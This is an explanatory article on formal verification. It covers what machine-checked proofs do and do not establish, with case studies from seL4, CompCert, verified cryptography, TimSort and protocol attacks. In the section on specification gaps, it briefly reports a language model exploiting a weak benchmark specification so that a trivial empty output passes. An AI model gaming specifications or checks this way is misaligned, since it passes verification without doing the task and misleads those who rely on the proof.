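# Formal verification as a basis for trust in AI infrastructure and institutions, and where proof-based assurance has failed

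## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware does what a precise description requires of it. Engineers write the description in a mathematical language, prove that the system meets it, and have a computer check every step of the proof. They use it mostly where a fault would be expensive or dangerous, such as in aircraft software, cryptography and processor design.

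Most software is not formally verified. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) reports that developers have stayed with code review and testing for the code they ship because these cost less. AI has raised interest in proof because AI systems write more and more code and have turned out to be good at writing proofs. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) put their share of Google's new code at over 25%. "Formally verified" may therefore become a common reason for trusting software, including the software around AI systems and the software that courts, election offices and regulators depend on. How good a reason it is depends on what the proof shows.

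### Testing and proof

A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For most programs, the chosen inputs are a tiny sample of the possible ones. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. Edsger Dijkstra concluded in *Structured programming* that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain, and that an argument for correctness should therefore rest on the program's text alone. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a function has only finitely many inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all, which takes 256 tests for a function of a single byte.

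Testing also takes too long when the tolerable failure rate is very low. Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be so rare that critical software may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* failure-free hours is only about 50%. A billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Airliners are nevertheless safe, because manufacturers have other information. If assessors are already 95% confident that the software contains no critical fault, then after *n* failure-free hours they can forecast roughly ten times as many more. A proof can supply part of that prior confidence, so in practice it complements testing.

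### The parts of a verification

A formal specification states in mathematical language what a program must do or must never do. It often combines a precondition, which describes the inputs the program has to handle, with a postcondition, which describes an acceptable result. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write specifications, gives the example of a program that searches an array for a number. The precondition is that the array is sorted, and the postcondition is that the program returns the leftmost position of the number, or −1 if the array does not contain it. Many specifications are much narrower and require only that a program never crashes or never reads memory outside its own area.

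A proof about code also needs a machine model, a mathematical description of the processor, memory and operating system on which the code runs. For example, a function might return −*x* when *x* is negative and *x* otherwise, and its specification might require that the result is never negative. The function is correct if the machine model has integers of unlimited size. If the model instead has 32-bit integers that wrap around at the limit, the same code fails for exactly one input, −2,147,483,648, because its positive counterpart does not fit into 32 bits.

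A machine-checked proof is a proof written out so fully that a program can check every step. People and AI systems write such proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, decides whether to accept a proof by applying a fixed list of rules. For example, once it has accepted "A" and "if A then B", it may accept "B". Everything else in the proof assistant, including any AI system that suggests steps, can be unreliable, because the kernel rejects a proof that contains a bad step. Designers therefore keep the kernel short enough for people to inspect. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching system whose whole trusted checker is 234 lines long.

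### How engineers obtain a proof

Model checking suits systems with a finite number of states. An engineer describes the states and the possible moves between them, and a tool examines every state the system can reach. If two programs share a lock, for example, the tool looks for a reachable state in which both hold it. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of moves that leads there. The number of states can grow too large to check one by one. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 combined states, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools can treat many states at once, but engineers still often check a simplified design instead of the finished code. Amazon Web Services did this with designs for its DynamoDB database, according to the consultancy Thoughtworks. Such a check doesn't establish that the finished code matches the design.

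In automated proof with logic solvers, a tool turns the program and its specification into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to a solver such as Z3. The solver searches for a counterexample, which for the absolute-value function above would be an *x* that makes the result negative. If it proves that no such *x* exists, the obligation holds for all inputs. If it finds one, the programmer has a concrete bug to look at. The solver may also stop without an answer, and then the programmer adds hints, typically a statement of what stays true each time a loop repeats. Verus, which checks Rust programs, works this way.

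Interactive proof is the most laborious method, but it applies to the widest range of problems. A person or an AI system guides the proof assistant through a series of intermediate results, and the assistant's kernel checks each one. The method can handle unbounded data and arguments too intricate for a solver to find. Engineers used it to verify the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, the two best-known verified programs. Interactive and solver-based proof overlap, since many tools combine solvers with steps that the user supplies.

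### A worked example: sorting a list

Sorting is the canonical example for any specification language, according to *Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a programming language whose compiler uses a large language model to turn specifications into code. Suppose that an engineer wants a program *sort* that puts a list of whole numbers in ascending order, and writes this specification:

> For every list *L*, and for all positions *i* < *j* in *sort*(*L*), the number at position *i* is no larger than the number at position *j*.

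If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program can meet it without sorting anything. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the specification for every input, because an empty list has no pair of positions that could break the rule. Any proof assistant will accept the short proof of this. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that a program that always returns [0, 0, 0] passes as well. Both proofs are correct, but the engineer left out the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input.

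The missing clause is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

> For every list *L*, each number occurs in *sort*(*L*) exactly as often as it occurs in *L*.

The empty list now fails on the input [3, 1, 3], because 3 occurs twice in the input and never in the output. A program that drops duplicates and returns [1, 3] fails too. For whole numbers, the two clauses together allow only one output per input, which lists the smallest number as many times as the input contains it, then the next smallest, and so on.

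Insertion sort does meet both clauses. It leaves an empty list unchanged. For a longer list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts that number just before the first element that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. To prove that the program is correct, the engineer first shows that inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list containing the old numbers plus the new one. The new list is in order because everything to the left of the inserted number is smaller and everything to the right is at least as large. The second step is induction on the length of the list. The empty list is in order and is a rearrangement of itself. If the program sorts every list of length *n* correctly, then by the first step it also sorts every list of length *n* + 1 correctly. The proof therefore covers every list, including those that no one will ever try.

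The two clauses do not cover how long the program takes, so a routine that needed a century to sort a thousand numbers could satisfy both. They also do not cover memory use or whether the customer wanted descending order.

The same kind of argument also helps with larger programs. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter* describes a proof about a sorting program tuned for modern processors. The work uncovered a bug that also exists in the original C++ version, though it cannot occur there with the default parameter values. The proof also showed that one part of the code could be simplified.

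Specifications with gaps like the one in the example occur in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests AI systems on writing code together with its proof, includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification requires the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result satisfies this for any input, because every number is absent from the result and also fails the condition of occurring in it once. The paper shows a language model exploiting this gap.

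One way to look for such gaps is to write a program that does as little as possible while still meeting the specification. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) has a language model write this program and then describe the problem it solves. If the description falls short of the original task, the specification is too weak. *VeriContest* (2026), a collection of programming-contest problems with specifications, checks for specifications that are too strict or too weak. A proof that known good code meets a specification shows that the specification is not too strict for that code. To check whether it is too weak, at least two experts review each problem, and automated tests try wrong answers that the specification should reject. Checking the specification therefore still depends on human judgement and testing.

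### The general form of a correctness theorem

*Neuro-Formal Verification* defines formal verification as the derivation of a proof of a formal property against a formal model of a program in an execution environment. Most theorems of this kind have the same shape. Let *x* be an input and *e* an environment, meaning everything outside the program that can affect it, such as the memory available or other programs running at the same time. Let *A* be the assumptions, *S* the specification, and *run*(*x*, *e*) the output that the machine model assigns to the program. The theorem is then:

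> For every *x* and every *e*: if *A*(*x*, *e*) holds, then *S*(*x*, *run*(*x*, *e*)) holds.

A machine-checked proof establishes that the output satisfies the specification for every input and every environment that satisfies the assumptions. This makes it stronger than testing, but it establishes nothing about cases in which the assumptions fail. The sorting proof assumes that "no larger than" is a total order, meaning that any two elements are comparable and the comparisons never run in a circle. Djinnlang requires a proof of this before it accepts the sorting program. Whole numbers meet the requirement, but ordinary floating-point numbers do not, because they include a special value, "not a number", that is neither smaller than, equal to, nor larger than anything else. If no real case satisfies the assumptions, the proof is vacuous, meaning that it is valid but doesn't apply to any real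 case.

### From proof to trust

A machine-checked proof establishes a theorem about mathematical objects, but someone who relies on software wants it to behave well on a real machine in real use. Four premises are needed to connect the theorem to that behavior, and an institution needs a fifth.

1. The specification matches what people need. Cliff Jones, one of the pioneers of the field, wrote in a passage that Bloomfield and Rushby quote that whether a specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".
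2. The proof covers the code that actually runs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* draws the line for programs written in Lean: to trust a proof about such a program, a user has to trust only the kernel, but to trust the compiled program the user has to trust the compiler as well. In older languages there is an earlier gap. The official definition of C is in English and leaves some behaviour open, so engineers prove things about a mathematical representation of the C code.
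3. The machine model and the assumptions match reality. The processor has to do arithmetic as the model describes, the memory has to keep its contents, and the inputs have to be of the expected kind.
4. The checker is sound, which means that it accepts only proofs of true statements. A soundness bug is an error that lets it accept a proof of something false.
5. Those who rely on the proof can tell what it proves.

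Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything the proof does not cover but that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. The case for verification is that it makes the trusted base much smaller, because without a proof a user has to trust every line of the program.

The fifth premise concerns what people know about the proof, and it can fail even when the software has no faults. Suppose an election office buys a "formally verified" program for counting votes. The proof may establish that the totals match the ballots, or only that the program never crashes. Officials who don't know which was proved have no more reason to trust the count in the first case than in the second. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean's kernel checks the proof, but a person has to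 read the statement to determine what it means. The manual also advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends that the recipient write the theorem statement in a trusted environment and then use a tool to confirm that the supplied proof proves that statement. An institution that can write its own statement mostly meets the fifth premise. Few can do so without outside help, and Bloomfield and Rushby observe that assessors generally review the developers' argument rather than redo the work.

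### Adding up the risks

Say that the software fails if it does something that its users needed it not to do. If the checker is sound, the theorem is true. If the proof covers the running code and the machine model and assumptions match reality, then the theorem applies to what the machine really does. If the specification also matches what people need, the software does not fail. A failure therefore requires at least one of the first four premises to be false. Write *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the chances that each is false. Then:

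> chance of failure ≤ chance that at least one premise is false ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄

The second step holds, whether or not the premises are independent, because the sum counts every case with a false premise at least once and counts cases with several false premises more than once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the general result, which it credits to Patrick Suppes, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion never exceeds the sum of its premises' uncertainties. It adds that the uncertainty can equal that sum when the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, so no better bound holds in every case.

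The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the sum behaves.

| Case | Specification wrong | Running code not covered | Machine model wrong | Checker unsound | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Perfect checker | 5% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Everything perfect except the specification | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
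| Specification risk halved, nothing else changed | 2.5% | 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 6.6% |

A perfect checker lowers the bound by a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the risk in the specification lowers it by two and a half points. Unless the specification improves, improving the other three premises cannot bring the bound below 5%.

Doubts about the steps of a long argument can add up in the same way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to part of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. The case concerns the risk that people misuse an advanced AI system for cyberattacks. The part examined has seven components, and each needs about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. With lower illustrative values, some only 60%, the doubts add up to more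 than 100%, so the bound on overall confidence gives no assurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) raise a serious objection to using the sum in this way. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, they call it highly conservative and no longer recommend it for general use. The sum treats every part of an argument as one more thing that can go wrong, although some parts back up others, as when testing and code analysis each catch faults that the other misses. They also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals. The objection has less force against the four premises here because none of them can stand in for another. For example, a sound checker does not correct a wrong specification. But the objection does affect how the four figures are estimated, since tests of the compiled program on the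 real machine are evidence about both the running code and the machine model, and also about the specification if the expected answers come from the users instead of the specification.

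## What verified systems have achieved

Verified systems that people have attacked, tested or relied on for years show how well the premises hold in practice. Several have done much better than comparable software without proofs, but it is harder to establish how much of the difference is due to the proofs.

### The theorems about seL4

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it out among all other programs. A fault there can undermine everything that runs on top. At roughly 10,000 lines of C, seL4 is small because it leaves every task it can to ordinary programs. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, calls it the most significant achievement in practical formal verification.

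The central theorem concerns functional correctness. Write Beh(*P*) for the set of all behaviors that a program or specification *P* allows. The developers proved in Isabelle that

> Beh(C code) ⊆ Beh(specification)

The specification therefore permits everything the C code can do, and may permit more. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the specification lets the scheduler pick any task that is ready to run, so the code can use any rule for choosing among those tasks. The specification permits no crashes or unsafe operations, so the C code has none.

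A further proof extends the chain to the machine code:

> Beh(binary) ⊆ Beh(C code) ⊆ Beh(specification)

The developers used the solvers Z3 and Sonolar to compare the compiler's output with the C code, so users of the verified binary don't have to trust the C compiler.

Two more theorems concern the programs that run on seL4. Each program holds capabilities, which are tokens that allow it to read or write particular objects, such as a region of memory. The integrity theorem shows that a running program cannot change any object it has no authority to write. The confidentiality theorem shows that if two system states look the same to a program and differ only in data it may not read, they still look the same to it after the system runs from each. This theorem does not cover what a program could learn by measuring time.

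Both theorems take the distribution of capabilities as given. If a designer gives a drone's camera software the capability to write to the flight controls, seL4 allows those writes.

### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

The US defense research agency DARPA tested this kind of isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Huang and colleagues report that seL4 kept the components on the helicopter's computer from interfering with each other and protected the computer against tampering.

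DARPA also hired a red team of professional hackers to try to break in. At the start of the program, the red team took over the quadcopter's original software. After the rebuild, DARPA gave the hackers far more help than a real attacker could expect. They had six weeks, access to the source code, and full control from the start of a Linux system that ran alongside the critical software and handled the camera. They could not get from there to the quadcopter's flight controls, and in 2015 they failed on the helicopter as well. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

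The integrity theorem predicts this result if the camera system has no capability to write to the flight software. The trials also tested assumptions that the theorem does not prove, because the hackers attacked a real machine and could have exploited any difference between it and the machine model. Still, six weeks of failed attacks do not rule out success by a more skilled or more patient team. The trials also tested the whole redesign, which went well beyond the operating-system kernel. For example, the engineers wrote flight software for the quadcopter in a language that prevents memory errors. The best-known accounts of the trials come from DARPA's program managers and the seL4 developers, who had an interest in the redesign's success.

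### CompCert and random testing

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, so a mistake in it can undo a proof about the source code. CompCert is a C compiler that its developers wrote and verified in Rocq. They proved that it has a property called semantic preservation:

> Beh(compiled program) ⊆ Beh(source program)

Compilation adds no new behaviors, so if every behavior of the source program meets a specification, every behavior of the compiled program does too. The theorem has the same form as the binary proof for seL4, but it covers any C program whose behavior the language defines.

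The developers split the compiler into about 20 passes with 11 intermediate languages to keep the proof manageable. For each verified pass, they proved that the steps of the translated program correspond to steps of the program it came from. If no pass adds a behavior, the whole sequence adds none. However, the compiler also preserves mistakes in the source program, so if the source divides by the wrong number, the machine code will too.

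CompCert has gone through an unusually demanding independent test. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that each end by printing a checksum of their variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, and avoids depending on the 52 kinds for which the standard allows more than one behavior.

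Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. They found 79 of these in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which is enough to hold up a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true.

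Yang and colleagues also found bugs in CompCert, but unverified parts of the compiler caused the wrong code. Six bugs were in the then-unverified front end, which processes the source code first. One of them affected the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && *x*). In C, the right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled code returned false.

Two more bugs came from an incomplete machine model. On PowerPC processors, the instruction that reserves memory for a function holds the amount in a 16-bit field, which allows at most 32,768 bytes. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes. The developers had left the limit out of the model because they assumed that the assembler, the next tool in line, would reject oversized values. It did, so these bugs never led to a faulty program. The researchers also found a few crashes.

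The front-end bugs were in running code that the proof did not cover, and the PowerPC bugs were in the machine model that the proof relied on. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the verified part to include conversions between number types, where the front end had gone wrong. The researchers then tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and could not find a case where the version under development in early 2011 produced wrong code. A later tool, Orion, tests compilers by changing parts of a program that a given input never reaches, which should leave the output for that input the same. According to Huang and colleagues, it revealed 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM and none in CompCert.

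The raw counts probably overstate what the proof achieved. GCC and LLVM perform more optimizations than CompCert, and each one can introduce bugs. Programs compiled with CompCert run 10–20% slower than those compiled with an optimizing version of GCC. Testing can also remove many bugs without any proof. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues with a million random programs, LLVM 2.4 produced wrong code for about 7.5% of them and LLVM 2.8 for about 0.0002%. The second figure makes LLVM 2.8 look more reliable than it was, because LLVM's developers had been fixing bugs found by Csmith between the two releases.

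A comparison within CompCert avoids some of these problems. The same project produced the verified and unverified parts, yet Csmith found wrong-code bugs only in the unverified front end. Csmith's designers aimed it mainly at the middle stages of a compiler, where most optimization happens. CompCert's proof covers those stages, so Csmith probably tested the verified part more rigorously.

CompCert also improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%, according to *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025). Makers of flight software have often switched off a compiler's optimizations because they could not be sure the optimizations were correct. CompCert's proof gives them a reason to leave the verified ones on.

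### Verified cryptography in everyday products

Cryptographic code is well suited to verification. Its published standards are precise enough to translate into formal specifications, and programmers often write intricate code to make it fast, where a small mistake can expose secrets. HACL* is a verified cryptographic library written in F*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and translated to C. It comes from Project Everest, a collaboration between Microsoft Research, the French research institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University.

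The HACL* developers proved that the code never accesses invalid memory locations and that, for every input, each algorithm produces the output its published standard requires. They also proved that secrets do not influence which branches the code takes or which memory addresses it uses. This rules out some ways of discovering a key by timing the code, but it does not rule out discovering one by measuring power consumption. For some constructions, they also proved that the design meets a standard definition of cryptographic security.

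In an early version, the specification was 801 lines long and the C code 7,225 lines, so a reviewer who relied on the proof had about a ninth as much to read. The trusted base was still large. Huang and colleagues list for it the F* checker, the Z3 solver, the translator from F* to C and usually an unverified C compiler.

EverCrypt combines HACL* with verified assembly code behind a single interface. *Project Everest* (2025), a retrospective by the team, lists products that contain the project's verified cryptography, including Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python, the WireGuard VPN and ElectionGuard, a toolkit for electronic voting. Some of the code was the fastest available when it came out. The developers could try riskier optimizations because the proof would fail if one changed the result. Another Everest tool, EverParse, generates verified code for reading binary data. Since 2021, Microsoft's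 Azure cloud has used it to check the headers that its virtual network adds to every message.

The project missed its most ambitious goal, a verified implementation of HTTPS, the protocol behind secure websites. The team never tackled HTTPS itself. It verified the part of TLS, the layer beneath HTTPS, that protects data in transit. But for the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a server agree on keys, it completed only a pen-and-paper security proof, which it never connected to the code. The work still helped users of other implementations by revealing several problems in the draft of TLS 1.3, which were fixed before the standard was published.

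Adoption by Firefox or Linux is weaker evidence of correctness than the Csmith study. It shows that experienced developers found the code fast and trustworthy enough to ship, but it does not show how many faults the code contains. According to the retrospective, a small trusted base is not always what matters most for adoption.

### How a failed proof exposed a bug in TimSort

Tim Peters wrote the sorting routine TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. In 2015, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to verify the Java version with KeY, a tool for proving properties of Java programs, but could not complete the proof because the code had a bug.

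TimSort finds stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It stores the lengths of the unmerged runs in a fixed-size array. To limit how many runs can pile up, the designers intended every run in the array to be longer than the next one and longer than the next two combined. If this holds, the lengths grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the newest run to the oldest, so an array with 40 places is enough for any list that Java can hold.

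To show that TimSort never writes past the end of the array, the team had to prove that both rules hold again after every round of merging. The proof failed because the program checked only the three newest runs. For example, runs of length 120, 80, 25 and 20 satisfy both rules before a new run of length 30 arrives.

1. The program finds that 25 is less than 20 + 30. It merges the runs of length 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30.
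2. It checks the three newest runs again. Since 80 is greater than 45 + 30, and 45 is greater than 30, it stops merging.
3. The second rule is now broken for the oldest run, because 120 is less than 80 + 45.

If enough of these violations build up, the array runs out of space. The team used this pattern to construct a list of about 67 million elements that crashed Java's sorting routine. They then changed the check to look one run further back and proved that this fixed the problem. Python's maintainers adopted the correction, while Java's initially just made the array larger.

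A proof attempt can fail because the tool gets stuck, even when the code is correct. Here the crash confirmed that the bug was real, and anyone can reproduce it without trusting KeY. Programmers had used TimSort for years without noticing the bug, and ordinary tests were very unlikely to include a list with the size and structure needed to trigger it.

### A survey of deployed systems

These well-known cases might be exceptions. Huang and colleagues surveyed a wider range of systems that were both formally verified and deployed. They counted a system as deployed if it was publicly available on the web or there was strong evidence that several users ran it in production. They searched the literature and, because many industrial projects never appear in academic journals, also sent out a questionnaire in December 2020. By October 2021 they had 65 candidates, of which 32 met their criteria.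 Their article describes 11 of these in detail.

The 32 systems include compilers, operating systems, a nuclear plant's protection system, a driverless airport shuttle and software for managing academic conferences. The researchers confirmed that 21 were still in use or under development. One of the largest is iFACTS, which helps British air traffic controllers predict conflicts between aircraft. It has about 250,000 lines of code and has been in full operation since 2011. Its developers concentrated on proving that the code was free of run-time errors such as division by zero. The tools generated 152,927 proof obligations and proved almost 99% of them automatically. The teams behind iFACTS and three other systems said that verification had reduced their costs.

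The survey also found common limitations. Twenty-two teams relied on some unverified element, such as an ordinary compiler or a hand-written interface. Fourteen reported performance problems, including slow proofs and slow programs. Seven said an average developer would find their methods difficult. Many of the initial candidate projects ended soon after completion because they were built for research.

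The survey cannot show whether verified systems have fewer faults than others, because its overview has no comparison group and no figures for faults after deployment. It records each system's verified properties, tools, size and effort. Teams also tend to publish their successes, and for proprietary systems the researchers often had to rely on the developers' own documents or on interviews with them. The researchers found little information about whether developers had verified later updates. The sample contains no healthcare or machine-learning software, and it predates the recent growth in AI-written proofs.

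### How much credit the proofs deserve

Most verified systems are small. Of the 28 systems for which the survey gives a size, 19 have fewer than 40,000 lines of code, whereas the Linux kernel has tens of millions. Small programs have fewer places for bugs and are easier to review and test. Developers of verified systems have often kept them small and simple to make the proof possible, so these systems would probably have fewer bugs than ordinary software even without the proof.

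The teams behind verified software are also unusual, and would probably write better software than average with any method. Most of the projects in the survey involved researchers, and every member of the team behind one verified library, EiffelBase 2, obtained a PhD in computer science. Andronick (2019), in *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)*, attributes the spread of seL4 partly to close cooperation between people from several disciplines, with both research and engineering skills.

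The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England shows that careful conventional engineering can produce high-quality code. After engineers had written the code, other analysts compared it with its specification. They raised about 2,000 comments, or one for every 30 lines. Around 40% of these led to minor changes or checks of the specification, but the analysts found no major problem. If the analysts had written the code with proofs from the start, people might well have credited the proofs for its quality.

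Some evidence suggests that the proofs themselves have an effect. The teams behind Microsoft's Hyper-V, Amazon's s2n and the conference system CoCon told Huang and colleagues that verification had revealed design flaws or subtle bugs that their usual quality checks had missed. TimSort is a similar case, and CompCert allows a comparison between verified and unverified parts of the same project. To measure the effect, researchers would need to have comparable teams build the same system with and without proofs, then count the faults in each version. Neither the survey nor the Csmith study made such a comparison, so the proofs' contribution to low bug counts cannot be separated from that of the teams' skill and the simplicity of their designs.

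## Correct proofs of the wrong specification

The first premise connecting a proof to trust is that the specification matches what people need. If it doesn't, users can get the wrong result even when the proof is correct and the program runs exactly as the machine model predicts. This is different from the problem of code that the proof did not cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that a tester found both bugs in lean-zip in such code.

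A specification can be wrong in at least four ways:

- It omits a requirement, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies.
- It copies a standard incorrectly. The proof then shows that the program matches the mistake.
- It assumes too weak an attacker. A security proof covers only the attacks that its description of the attacker allows.
- It rests on assumptions that can never hold, which makes the proof vacuous.

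### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network, here called Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Alice's public key but only Alice can decrypt it. The protocol has three messages, not counting the steps in which Alice and Bob fetch each other's public keys from a server. *Na* and *Nb* are nonces, random numbers that Alice and Bob each generate for a single session.

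1. Alice sends Bob *Na* and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob sends Alice *Na* and *Nb*, encrypted with Alice's public key.
3. Alice sends Bob *Nb*, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when *Na* comes back, Alice concludes that Bob is answering. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when *Nb* comes back. They now share two numbers that nobody else should know, which they can use to protect the rest of the conversation.

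In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analyzed the protocol in a logic of authentication, now called BAN logic. They translated each message into a formula about what its sender believes, listed what Alice and Bob believe at the start, and applied the rules of the logic by hand. One rule lets Bob conclude that Alice sent a message if it contains a secret that he believes only the two of them share. They found a weakness in how Alice and Bob obtain public keys, because nothing shows that the server's answers are recent. Otherwise they derived the result the designers wanted, that Alice and Bob each end up believing they share the nonces only with each other.

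In 1995, Gavin Lowe published an attack in which Alice chooses to start a session with the attacker, Mallory, who is an ordinary user of the network.

1. Alice sends Mallory *Na* and her name, encrypted with Mallory's public key.
2. Mallory decrypts the message, encrypts it again with Bob's public key, and sends it to Bob under Alice's name.
3. Bob replies with *Na* and *Nb*, encrypted with Alice's public key. Mallory cannot read the reply, so he passes it on to Alice.
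4. Alice recognizes *Na* and takes the message for Mallory's answer. She sends *Nb* back to Mallory, encrypted with his public key.
5. Mallory decrypts *Nb* and sends it to Bob, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, but Mallory knows both nonces. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can order a transfer from Alice's account.

In their 1989 analysis, Burrows, Abadi and Needham assumed that every participant in the protocol is honest, and the attack works because Mallory is not. They allowed for hostile intruders on the network, but wrote that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants. Their translation of the third message also added a statement that *Na* is a secret between Alice and Bob. The real message contains only *Nb*, and in the attack Alice sends it believing that she shares the nonces with Mallory.

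A proof assistant would not have caught the problem, because the error was not in the steps of the 1989 derivation. In a 1996 paper, Lowe described the attacker differently, as an intruder who could also take part as a legitimate user. He used the model checker FDR to examine a small system with such an intruder, and FDR found the attack. Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice, who expects Mallory's name, stops before she reveals *Nb*. FDR found no attack on the repaired version of the small system, and Lowe argued by hand that larger systems were safe too. Lawrence Paulson later gave machine-checked proofs about the repaired protocol in Isabelle.

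### Key reinstallation in WPA2

WPA2 is a security standard for Wi-Fi. A client, such as a phone, and an access point start with a shared secret, which usually comes from the network's password. They then agree on a fresh session key in a four-way handshake:

1. The access point sends a nonce.
2. The client chooses its own nonce, computes the session key from the shared secret and both nonces, and sends its nonce to the access point.
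3. The access point computes the same key and sends a confirmation.
4. The client acknowledges the confirmation and installs the key, which means that it starts to encrypt data with it.

In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved by hand, using Protocol Composition Logic, that the WPA2 Wi-Fi handshake keeps the session key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack (KRACK) against it.

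The attack exploits the way WPA2 encrypts data. The sender numbers its packets and uses the session key and the packet number to generate a string of bits *k*, which it combines with the message *p* to get the encrypted packet *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*. The symbol ⊕ means that a bit of the result is 1 exactly when the two input bits differ. If the sender uses the same key and packet number for two messages, *k* cancels out:

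> *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*p*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

An eavesdropper who knows or can guess one message can then work out the other.

To cause this, the attacker relays the traffic between client and access point but holds back the client's acknowledgment. When the acknowledgment doesn't arrive, the access point resends its confirmation, as the standard requires. The client acknowledges it again and reinstalls the same key, which resets its packet numbers, so its next packets reuse numbers it has already used with that key. The result was worse on Android 6.0, where the Wi-Fi software had already erased the key from memory and so installed a key made entirely of zeros.

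Vanhoef and Piessens noted that their attack does not contradict the 2005 theorem. The attacker never learns the session key from the handshake, and the client and access point have identified each other correctly. But the formal model did not cover installing the key, so it had no rule about when or how often a client may do so. The missing requirement was that a client install each session key only once.

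A proof that a client followed the standard would not have prevented the attack, and requiring one might have ruled out a safe design. Windows and iOS ignored repeated confirmations, which violated the standard but protected them against this version of the attack. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues modeled WPA2 again in Tamarin, a tool that constructs and checks proofs about protocols. Their model included key installation and packet numbers, and they proved that the patched protocol resists key reinstallation.

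### Cryptographic code that AI agents wrote and proved

The first two cases involve proofs about protocol designs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes similar faults in working code. Tobias Philipp, of the German company secunet, had AI agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. SPARK's prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, but the software still contained faults.

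One was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. FrodoKEM spreads a message over an 8 × 8 table of numbers. Its three versions use messages of 128, 192 and 256 bits, so they need to store two, three and four bits per number. The agent's code always stored two. It passed the official test vectors, which are published inputs with their correct outputs, for the smallest version, but those for the larger versions exposed the fault.

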